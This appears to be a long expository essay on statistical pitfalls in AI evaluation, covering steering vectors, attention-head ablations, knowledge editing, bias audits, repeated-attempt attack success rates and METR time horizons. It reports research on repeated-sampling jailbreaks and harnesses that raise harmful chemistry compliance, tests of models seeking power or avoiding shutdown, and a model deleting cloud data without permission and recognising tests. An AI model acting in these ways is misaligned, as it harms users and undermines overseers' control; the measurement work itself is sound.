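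The ratio measures how closely the differences agree in direction. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be 1 divided by the ratio, so ratios of 2 and 4 would correspond to similarities of 0.5 and 0.25. Across the 36 datasets, Braun found that higher similarity was associated with larger mean effects and fewer reversals. Before steering, a researcher can therefore check the training data for low similarity, which suggests a smaller mean effect and more reversals.

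Braun points out that this is a correlation, and another result in the thesis suggests that agreement alone isn't enough for reliable steering. Adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour made the training differences agree much more closely but didn't make steering clearly more reliable. Perhaps the repeated instructions gave every difference a shared component that had little to do with how the model chooses an answer.

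The training prompts also affected which examples moved the wrong way. Two vectors for the same behaviour could have similar average effects while their effects on individual examples were only weakly or even negatively related. An example is therefore "anti-steerable" only with respect to a particular vector, and another vector for the same behaviour may work on it.

### Reversals caused by answer letters

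Some of these reversals may come from the multiple-choice format. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 to the logit difference in favour of the target behaviour and also adds 2.5 in favour of whichever answer is labelled A. The effect is +3 when the target answer is A and −2 when it is B. If the target answer is A half the time, this gives the last row of the opening table. The mean of +0.5 then correctly estimates the effect on the behaviour, because averaging cancels the effect of the letter. The effect does reverse in 50% of the test items, but that figure would be misleading for conversations in which answers have no letters.

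Tan and colleagues found such biases even though they had balanced the letters (and "Yes" and "No", where relevant) when building and testing the vectors. One dataset was easier to steer towards A and another towards B. In some datasets, these two features explained much of the variation between examples, but in others most of it remained unexplained, so the objection accounts for only part of the unreliability.

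A more direct test is to change the labels after building the vector. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset of behaviours that are taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built the vectors with these categories labelled A, B and C, then tested the five other ways of assigning the letters. With the original labels, steering shifted the log-likelihood gap between target and alternative by 4.63. After relabelling, the shift ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 towards the old letter and from −0.97 to 2.18 towards the intended meaning. On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements, steering followed the meaning more than the letter under all five assignments.

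NormBank is a harsher test than the earlier studies because Gao and colleagues built the vectors without varying the letters. A vector averaged over both letters should have less of this bias.

Even with the letters removed, the multiple-choice mean may not carry over to ordinary text. Gao and colleagues applied published vectors to two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector produced a large gain on multiple-choice questions but no detectable increase in written answers. The sycophancy vector, for telling users what they want to hear, lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made the written answers more sycophantic.

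Effects can also cancel between steering strengths. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the mean hallucination score of written answers was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A straight line fitted to the three points has a slope of about zero, so a slope-based summary like Tan and colleagues' would miss the effect. In the same study, the sycophancy score rose steadily from 1.35 to 2.29 to 2.77, which a slope describes well.

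### Heads that work against each other

Components of a model can also have opposite effects that cancel when researchers remove them together. Wang (2026, *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*) studied attention heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt gave four pairs of numbers, with each pair labelled A or B under a hidden rule, such as A if the sum is above 7, and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang identified "writers", heads that support the right label, and "cancellers", heads that oppose it, then set their outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The table shows how this changed the mean logit difference in two of the models.

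| Model and kind of rule | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, comparisons | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B, comparisons | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 |
| Pythia-410M, divisibility | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 |
| Pythia-1B, divisibility | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 |

On the comparison rules, removing only the six cancellers from Pythia-410M raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%. Removing all 14 heads would leave the mean unchanged, so a researcher who did only that might conclude that the heads were irrelevant.

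Effects on different prompts can also cancel. On the divisibility rules, removing both groups from Pythia-410M lowered the mean logit difference by 0.14 but raised accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. A few large losses probably outweighed many small gains that corrected wrong answers.

Wang classified the heads by averaging ratios, and excluded prompt pairs with small denominators to avoid the instability that affects faithfulness scores. That left 96 to 121 of the 200 pairs in each setting, so the labels "writer" and "canceller" are based on about half of the pairs.

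A head's role can also depend on the task. In Pythia-410M, a group of heads that acted as cancellers on one of the rule tasks supported the right answer on an antonym task. Averaging their effects over a mix of the two tasks could therefore make this influential group look unimportant.

Adding up separate effects works only if the components don't respond to each other. In Wang's six settings, the effect of removing both groups was within 0.09 of the sum of the separate effects. The components do interact in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, where "negative heads" reduce the score of the right name. When *Copy Suppression* (2023) replaced what these heads receive from the name movers with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names, the heads paid almost equal attention to the right and wrong names. Disabling the name movers therefore also makes the negative heads reduce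 the right name's score less, which helps explain why the model's logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found a negative head playing a similar but weaker role in a task about the colours of objects.

### Where a model stores a fact and where to edit it

Researchers have also relied on averages over many facts when trying to edit what a model knows. They use causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the layers that carry a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and records how much of the lost probability returns.

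On average, restoring early and middle layers has the largest effect. This motivated ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing the weights of one such layer, for example so that the model completes the sentence with a different city. Earlier researchers had supported this choice by comparing, layer by layer, the average tracing effect across facts with the average editing success across facts. But both averages can be high in the same layers even if the tracing results for an individual fact don't help predict which layer to edit for that fact.

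Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing effects predict editing success, using 652 facts known to the 28-layer model GPT-J. Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that editing methods such as ROME use. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding each fact's tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

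These percentages are limited evidence because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues address this with other editing methods and other kinds of edit. For these, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Their results cover short English facts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

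The relationship may also be weak because a single trace is an unstable measurement. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. If a trace depends this much on wording, it would predict editing success poorly even if the fact had a definite location.

Averaging works better when researchers average editing success itself. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) compared editing the best single layer for a whole dataset with editing the best layer for each fact. The single layer usually achieved more than 95% accuracy on the edited facts. The largest gaps between the two were on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text.

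| Model, on WikiBio | Best layer for each fact | Best single layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 89.0% | 82.6% | 68.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.0% | 85.4% | 68.2% |

The figures for each fact's best layer are upper bounds, because Datta and colleagues tried every layer and picked the best one afterwards. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), choosing layers for each input in advance raised the success rate of edits from 95.2% to 96.0% compared with layers chosen by tracing, but lowered the rate at which edits carried over to related inputs from 93.3% to 91.1%.

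Tracing can still identify a rough region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Both tracing and editing pointed to early and middle layers at the last word of the subject. The two ranges didn't match exactly, so they chose which layers to edit by measuring how well edits worked.

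Successfully editing a fact at one location in a model doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which optimised edits at random locations changed a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

### Average gaps in bias audits

Bias audits often ask a model to make the same decision about people who differ only in a demographic feature. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) did this for 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. It measured discrimination as an average gap in the log-odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man.

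An average gap of zero can mean that the feature never matters, or that it helps in some decisions and hurts in others. Suppose being a woman raises the log-odds of approval by 1 for loans and lowers them by 1 for rental applications. The average gap across the two is zero, but approving loans for some women doesn't help others who are refused a flat.

An average gap of zero in log-odds doesn't even guarantee equal approval rates. If men's approval rates are 99% for loans and 50% for rentals, the same gaps put women's rates at 99.6% and 26.9%. With equal numbers of both decisions, the model approves 74.5% of men and 63.3% of women. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the gap for each kind of decision, in both log-odds and percentage points.

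A bias score can also improve because a model answers less often. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that, on ambiguous questions in the BBQ benchmark, the score is how far the model's answers lean towards a stereotype, multiplied by the share of questions it answers instead of saying that nobody can tell. If the lean is 0.4 and the model answers half the questions, its score is 0.20. If steering makes it answer only a tenth, the score falls to 0.04 with the same lean.

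### Effects on one patient and on one prompt

Medical researchers often have to rely on averages because they can't observe a drug's effect on a single patient. If half of the untreated patients in a trial recover and 60% of the treated patients do, the drug might have helped 10% of patients and harmed none, or helped 50% and harmed 40%. The trial results fit both possibilities because each patient either took the drug or didn't. Patients with a chronic illness can be observed both with and without the drug, but their condition may change in between.

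An evaluator can run each prompt in both conditions. If the outcome is a logit difference, one run per condition gives the effect for that prompt exactly, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware. This provides the whole distribution of effects without further runs, so there is little reason to publish only the mean. However, the effect may differ if the prompt is worded differently.

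Sampling answers adds noise to prompt-by-prompt comparisons. If an instruction has no effect, and the model answers each prompt correctly with probability one half with or without it, an evaluator who compares success rates on each prompt will still find apparent gains and losses.

| Runs per prompt in each condition | Standard error of one prompt's effect | Apparent mean absolute effect | Prompts that seem to get worse |
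|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 points | 50 points | 25% |
| 10 | 22 points | 18 points | 41% |
| 100 | 7 points | 6 points | 47% |

More runs shrink the apparent effects, but the share of prompts that seem to get worse rises towards 50% because exact ties become rarer. That share is therefore meaningless for sampled answers unless the evaluator accounts for noise. To check for noise, the evaluator can use half of the runs to pick out the prompts that seem to get worse, then measure the effect on those prompts in the other half. If the losses were noise, they will average about zero in the second half.

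Because of noise, an evaluator with a fixed number of runs must also choose between testing many prompts and measuring the effect on each one precisely. With 10,000 runs per condition, an evaluator could run 1,000 prompts 10 times each and estimate the mean effect on those prompts with a standard error of 0.7 points. Detecting a 10-point effect on a single prompt takes about 200 runs per condition, so the same 10,000 runs would cover only 50 prompts.

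## Repeated attempts and curves fitted to pooled tasks

Running each prompt once gives the most precise mean for a fixed number of runs, but systems with the same mean can behave very differently when users repeat a prompt. For example, two systems can each fail on 1% of single tries, one because every prompt has a 1% chance of failing on each try, and the other because 1% of prompts always fail and the rest never do.

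| Tries per prompt | Prompts with a failure, first system | Prompts with a failure, second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

If a prompt fails with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is 1 − (1−p)ᵏ. Over n prompts, the expected share with a failure is

$$F(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[1 - (1-p_i)^k\right]$$

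The expression in brackets is concave in p, so for a given mean failure rate, its average is highest when every prompt has the same p. If the mean failure rate is 1%, the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 63%. Running each prompt just twice helps to distinguish the two systems. With 1,000 prompts, about 10 would fail both times in the second system, and probably none would in the first.

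The two systems are equally risky if every try uses a new prompt drawn at random. Each try then has a 1% chance of failing in either system, so 100 tries produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

### Any failure in three runs

The number of tries can also change a comparison. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four GPT models alone and inside five scientific agent harnesses, which connect a model to instructions and tools. They sampled three responses from each system to each of 50 harmful chemistry requests. They calculated the attack success rate both as the mean over the three runs and as the share of requests with at least one harmful response.

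| Harness, model and wording | Mean of three runs, without and with harness | Change | Any of three runs, without and with harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent, GPT-5.2, direct requests | 1.3%, 50.0% | +48.7 points | 2%, 72% | +70 points |
| STELLA, GPT-5.6-Luna, past-tense requests | 26.7%, 22.7% | −4 points | 36%, 40% | +4 points |

DrugAgent made GPT-5.2 much less safe by either measure. Over three runs, 72% of requests succeeded at least once. If each request had succeeded half the time, the figure would have been 87.5%, so some requests were much more likely to succeed than others.

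The sign changes for STELLA because its harmful responses were spread over more requests. GPT-5.6-Luna alone gave 40 harmful responses across 18 requests, while STELLA gave 34 across 20. The difference of two requests is too small to show that STELLA made the model safer or less safe, and STELLA's mean has a standard error of 4.1 points.

### How exponentials average to a power law

The same arithmetic applies to repeated attempts at a problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that the problem is still unsolved after k attempts is (1−p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. The average of this probability over many problems can fall much more slowly.

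For example, if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average unsolved share is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, 10% of problems remain unsolved after 9 tries and 1% after 99. If instead every problem had the same success probability and 10% remained after 9 tries, only one in 100 billion would remain after 99. The unsolved share falls more slowly when probabilities vary because the easy problems tend to be solved first, leaving the hard ones. After k tries, most of the unsolved problems have a success probability of about 1/k or less.

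More generally, suppose the density of success probabilities near zero is about Cpᵇ⁻¹, where b and C are positive constants. For small p, (1−p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ. Substituting u = kp gives, for large k,

$$\int e^{-kp}\,C p^{b-1}\,dp \approx C k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-u}u^{b-1}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}$$

The last integral, Γ(b), doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share is proportional to k⁻ᵇ, which is a power law. An even spread corresponds to b = 1, and a smaller b means more problems are nearly impossible. With b = 0.3, multiplying the number of tries by ten only halves the unsolved share.

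Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this argument to explain a pattern that two earlier groups had found. The negative log of the average success rate, which is close to the unsolved share when that share is small, fell as a power law in the number of tries. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed data from Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems, and from attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B using 159 harmful prompts. On each problem or prompt, the negative log of the success rate fell exponentially with the number of tries.

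They also proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of success probabilities p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B, whose average improved faster than any power law, fits this explanation. The attacks succeeded on every prompt within the number of tries allowed, so no tail of nearly impossible prompts slowed the average down.

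An attacker who keeps repeating one prompt has the same chance of success on the thousandth try as on the first, even though the slowing fall in the average failure rate makes later tries look less useful. The power law must also end eventually on any fixed set of problems. Once the hardest solvable problem accounts for almost all the failures that more tries could remove, the average failure rate falls exponentially towards a floor set by the problems the model can never solve.

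Schaeffer and colleagues propose forecasting the exponent from the distribution of single-try success rates instead of from the average curve. Many problems have no successes in the sample, so their exact probabilities are unknown, but the number of such problems still helps fit the distribution's tail. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method reduced the relative error about tenfold compared with fitting a line to the average curve. On the real data, where the true exponent is unknown, the two methods roughly agreed.

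### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

When a single harmful output can do damage, the prompts most likely to produce one matter most, and a small test can easily miss them. If one prompt in 10,000 always produces harmful output, a test of 500 random prompts has a 95% chance of including no such prompts. A million queries from the same population would include about 100.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict such failures before they occur. The researchers measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour, even when that chance is far below 1%. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and assume that, at high scores, the log of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend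 it to higher scores.

On this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the riskiest prompt by the same constant. If the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, the constant is 2/3. The forecast is then 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

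Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

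A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts, did worse because most prompts were a poor guide to the most dangerous ones. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method.

The tail method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere, with system prompts in place of requests. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. But when no tested system prompt had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the tail method and 0.18 for the bell curve.

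These forecasts depend on only ten prompts, so a different test set can change them considerably. Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's responses. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but a deployed model may receive billions of queries.

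### How METR fits a time horizon

Pooling can also change the shape of a curve fitted across tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, introduced the best-known example, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI system is predicted to succeed half the time.

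The version that METR used for models released up to May 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second to 30 hours. METR usually sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, and uses an estimate when it lacks reliable times. Each AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

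$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%:

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a slope of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. With a slope of 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

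Mixing unlike tasks makes the slope shallower. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 15 minutes on one kind of task and 4 hours on another, with a slope of 2 on each. If the two kinds are equally common at every length, the average success rates are:

| Human time | First kind | Second kind | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 61% | 99.8% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 94% | 50% |
| 5 hours | 0.2% | 39% | 20% |

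On either kind of task, the AI's success rate falls from 80% to 20% as tasks become four times as long, but in the pool the same drop requires tasks to become 25 times as long. The pooled 50% horizon is one hour, although the AI's success rate isn't near 50% on either kind of one-hour task. The pooled 80% horizon is 12 minutes, but it would be 30 minutes if every task had a 50% horizon of one hour and the same slope of 2. This is the same attenuation that shrinks a pooled log-odds slope. The 12-minute horizon is correct for a task drawn at random from this mix, but not for either kind alone.

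METR's data show a similar mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would solve 98% of them at least once in six tries, but it solved only about two thirds at least once.

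Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AIs. In 83% of AI-task pairs, every run had the same result. That figure would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent, with the success rates given by the fitted curves.

Pooling tasks can also produce a power law here. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that success may decline exponentially with task length, as it would if an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of human time. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon. But if this failure rate varied between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the pooled success rate for tasks of length t would be exactly 1/(1 + t/h), which is METR's curve with a slope of 1. For long tasks, that curve falls as a power law, even though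 success on tasks with any one failure rate falls exponentially.

### What a shallow slope does to the two horizons

In the example with two kinds of task, pooling lowered the 80% horizon and left the 50% horizon at the geometric mean of the separate horizons. A fitted curve can also move the 50% horizon, especially for a strong AI. Few tasks in METR's suite are longer than such an AI's horizon, so the data hold the curve in place mainly at shorter lengths. Take two curves that both give odds of success of 2 to 1 on three-hour tasks:

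| Slope | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 hours | 6 hours |
| 0.5 | 45 minutes | 12 hours |

The shallower curve halves the 80% horizon and doubles the 50% horizon.

A March research note from METR (2026) shows that this happens in practice. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there strongly influences the fit. If the curve gives a failure a one-in-a-thousand chance, that failure lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure on a task with even odds. The fit reduces this effect by making the slope shallower.

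To test the effect, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its results strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. METR (2026) also explained in a January note that an AI that improves on very hard tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the same two parameters must describe the whole curve.

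Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect, since some tasks labelled as two hours long are really shorter and others longer. METR estimates that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. To estimate the effect of these errors, METR added more noise to the lengths, refitted the curve and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. METR considers these corrections very uncertain.

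METR also tried other reasonable curves, which for recent models lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Most of these results stayed within METR's confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. Using one slope for all AIs gave the best predictions on task families left out of the fit. METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. Removing the public tasks cut the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few machine-learning tasks.

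The slope matters even more at high reliability. If we extended the two curves in the table above to 99% success, the first would give a horizon of 3.6 minutes and the second 4.4 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. The January note estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of errors, no AI could reach 99% at any length.

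### A flat stretch that the logistic curve hides

In METR's formula, each doubling of human time reduces an AI's log-odds of success by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated how difficulty rises with human time, using one flexible curve for all the AIs. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the log of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

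They compared two versions of their method with METR's single-slope variant by predicting results on task families left out of the fit. Both versions had better average scores on all 12 measures of accuracy. The estimated horizons changed most for AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially. Their statistical model also gives each AI an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to the horizons from the single-slope logistic model, and closer to them than their own model's horizons were. The usual plot may therefore track general ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship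 between human time and difficulty could flatten or steepen again for longer tasks.

METR has since extended its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes new tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Longer tasks should help to estimate the far end of the curve. But if AIs do worse on open-ended tasks than on coding tasks that take people equally long, fitting one curve to both would make the slope shallower.

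## What different safety claims need from a summary

Developers use test results to support several kinds of safety claim, and a summary that suits one kind can be useless for another. The average failure rate helps predict the total harm a model will do. But a model with a low average could still fail badly for one group of users, and an attacker could still find the few inputs that defeat its safeguards.

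| Claim | Estimand | Suitable summary | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment will cause little harm | Expected harm per request in real use | Subgroup failure rates weighted by each subgroup's share of real use | Quoting the average from a test with a different mix |
| One system is safer than another | Difference in failure probability under the same conditions | Difference on the same prompts, with the same number of tries and equally accurate scoring | Comparing rates that count failures differently |
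| No user group is badly served | Highest failure rate of any group | Rate and upper bound for each group, with groups fixed in advance | Quoting the overall average, or the worst of many noisy rates |
| A catastrophic failure is rarer than a stated rate | Probability of that failure per request | Upper bound, with the number of independent trials | Treating zero observed failures as zero risk |
| A safeguard or mechanism works on every input | Worst result on any permitted input | Proof or exhaustive check, or else the worst result found and the effort spent looking | Inferring it from a high average |

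### Expected harm in deployment

Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of everyday requests and on 4% of requests about drug doses. A test with equal numbers of both gives an average failure rate of 2.05%. If 99% of real requests are everyday ones, standardising to that mix gives

$$0.99 \times 0.1\% + 0.01 \times 4\% = 0.139\%$$

The test average is about 15 times too high for this deployment. Over a million requests, it would predict 20,500 failures instead of 1,390.

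A failure rate also treats all failures as equally bad. If a failure about doses does 50 times as much harm as an everyday one, requests about doses account for 95% of the expected harm, although they make up 1% of requests and produce 29% of failures. The failure rate also depends on how common each type of request is, which developers may know only roughly. If 2% of requests concern doses instead of 1%, the failure rate rises to 0.178%.

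A test with 1,000 prompts of each kind estimates this rate inefficiently. Its standard error is 0.10 percentage points, because everyday requests carry 99% of the weight and only about one of those 1,000 prompts will fail. Using 1,882 everyday prompts and 118 about doses would cut the standard error to 0.074 points, the lowest possible with 2,000 prompts. But it would nearly triple the standard error for requests about doses, from 0.6 to 1.8 points. An evaluator who wants precise estimates of both the overall rate and the rate for requests about doses needs more prompts.

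Reweighting can't help if the test leaves out kinds of request that users make. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public benchmarks of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks was about 0.18, where 1 means identical, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was less than 0.06. Kaur points out that the queries represent ordinary use, so the benchmarks could still resemble what attackers send.

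The unit of counting also has to match the claim. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses in 4 of 328 cases, or 1.2%. Each case was a prompt to which Anthropic had sampled five responses. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 0.24% and 1.2% of all responses were harmful. Expected harm depends on this share because users receive responses, but nobody can calculate the exact share from the published figures.

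System cards, the reports that developers publish on how they tested a model, often contain averages that don't suit claims about average use. The main safety benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) consist of difficult conversations on which earlier models had done poorly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent average use. A simulated deployment in the same card comes closer to average use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, continue each one with simulated tools. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%).

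If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 69%. The result applies to OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a direct measure of safety for outside users. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed such signs.

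### One system is safer than another

Researchers often compare systems by attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts judged to have produced unwanted behaviour. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. First, the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. This requires stating what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, what resources the attacker has, and how the results of several tries are combined into one verdict. Second, the rates must measure those quantities accurately.

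One comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined fails the first condition. A published study reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another on the same model. But the first method generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring program picked the most promising one, while the second method generated only one response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, 392 responses include at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

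They then repeated part of the study on two Llama 2 models, using 100 harmful requests and 49 settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings. Yet the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 responses rose with randomness. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance to a small one, and small chances add up over repeated tries. A claim that one system is safer therefore has to specify the number of tries.

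The second condition can fail because the judge makes mistakes. Let α be the true share of harmful responses, t the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. The expected attack success rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both systems, but the measured rates of harmful responses are 46% and 60%. The judge flags a fraction t of the harmful responses and a fraction f of the safe ones, with t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the first system, and t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the second. One study found a similar difference in practice. Its judges often mistook a safe kind of response by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. An evaluator who knows t and f can recover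 the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by t − f, which gives 50% for both systems in the example. To estimate t and f, people have to label a sample of each system's responses.

The requests may not be harmful either. In one widely used set of 160, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests when researchers simply asked. Some of these requests were harmless, such as asking for tips on dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly would not for two, while the other seven were borderline.

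Prompt selection can also favour the newer model. OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts came from attack programs instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says low scores for those models are expected. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a different 10% of prompts. If a test includes only prompts that defeated the older model, the older model will fail every time and the newer one never will. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attack program that hadn't supplied training data for Astra. This helps check that Astra didn't merely learn the attacks it saw in training, but it doesn't remove the selection against older models. The simulated deployment is a fairer comparison because OpenAI didn't choose the tasks based on whether they had defeated Sol.

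Running both systems on the same prompts also makes a comparison more precise. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference in scores on each question, then the standard error of those differences. If the two systems' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of questions would. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a software package that also favours paired comparisons and does not report statistics for fewer than 15 items.

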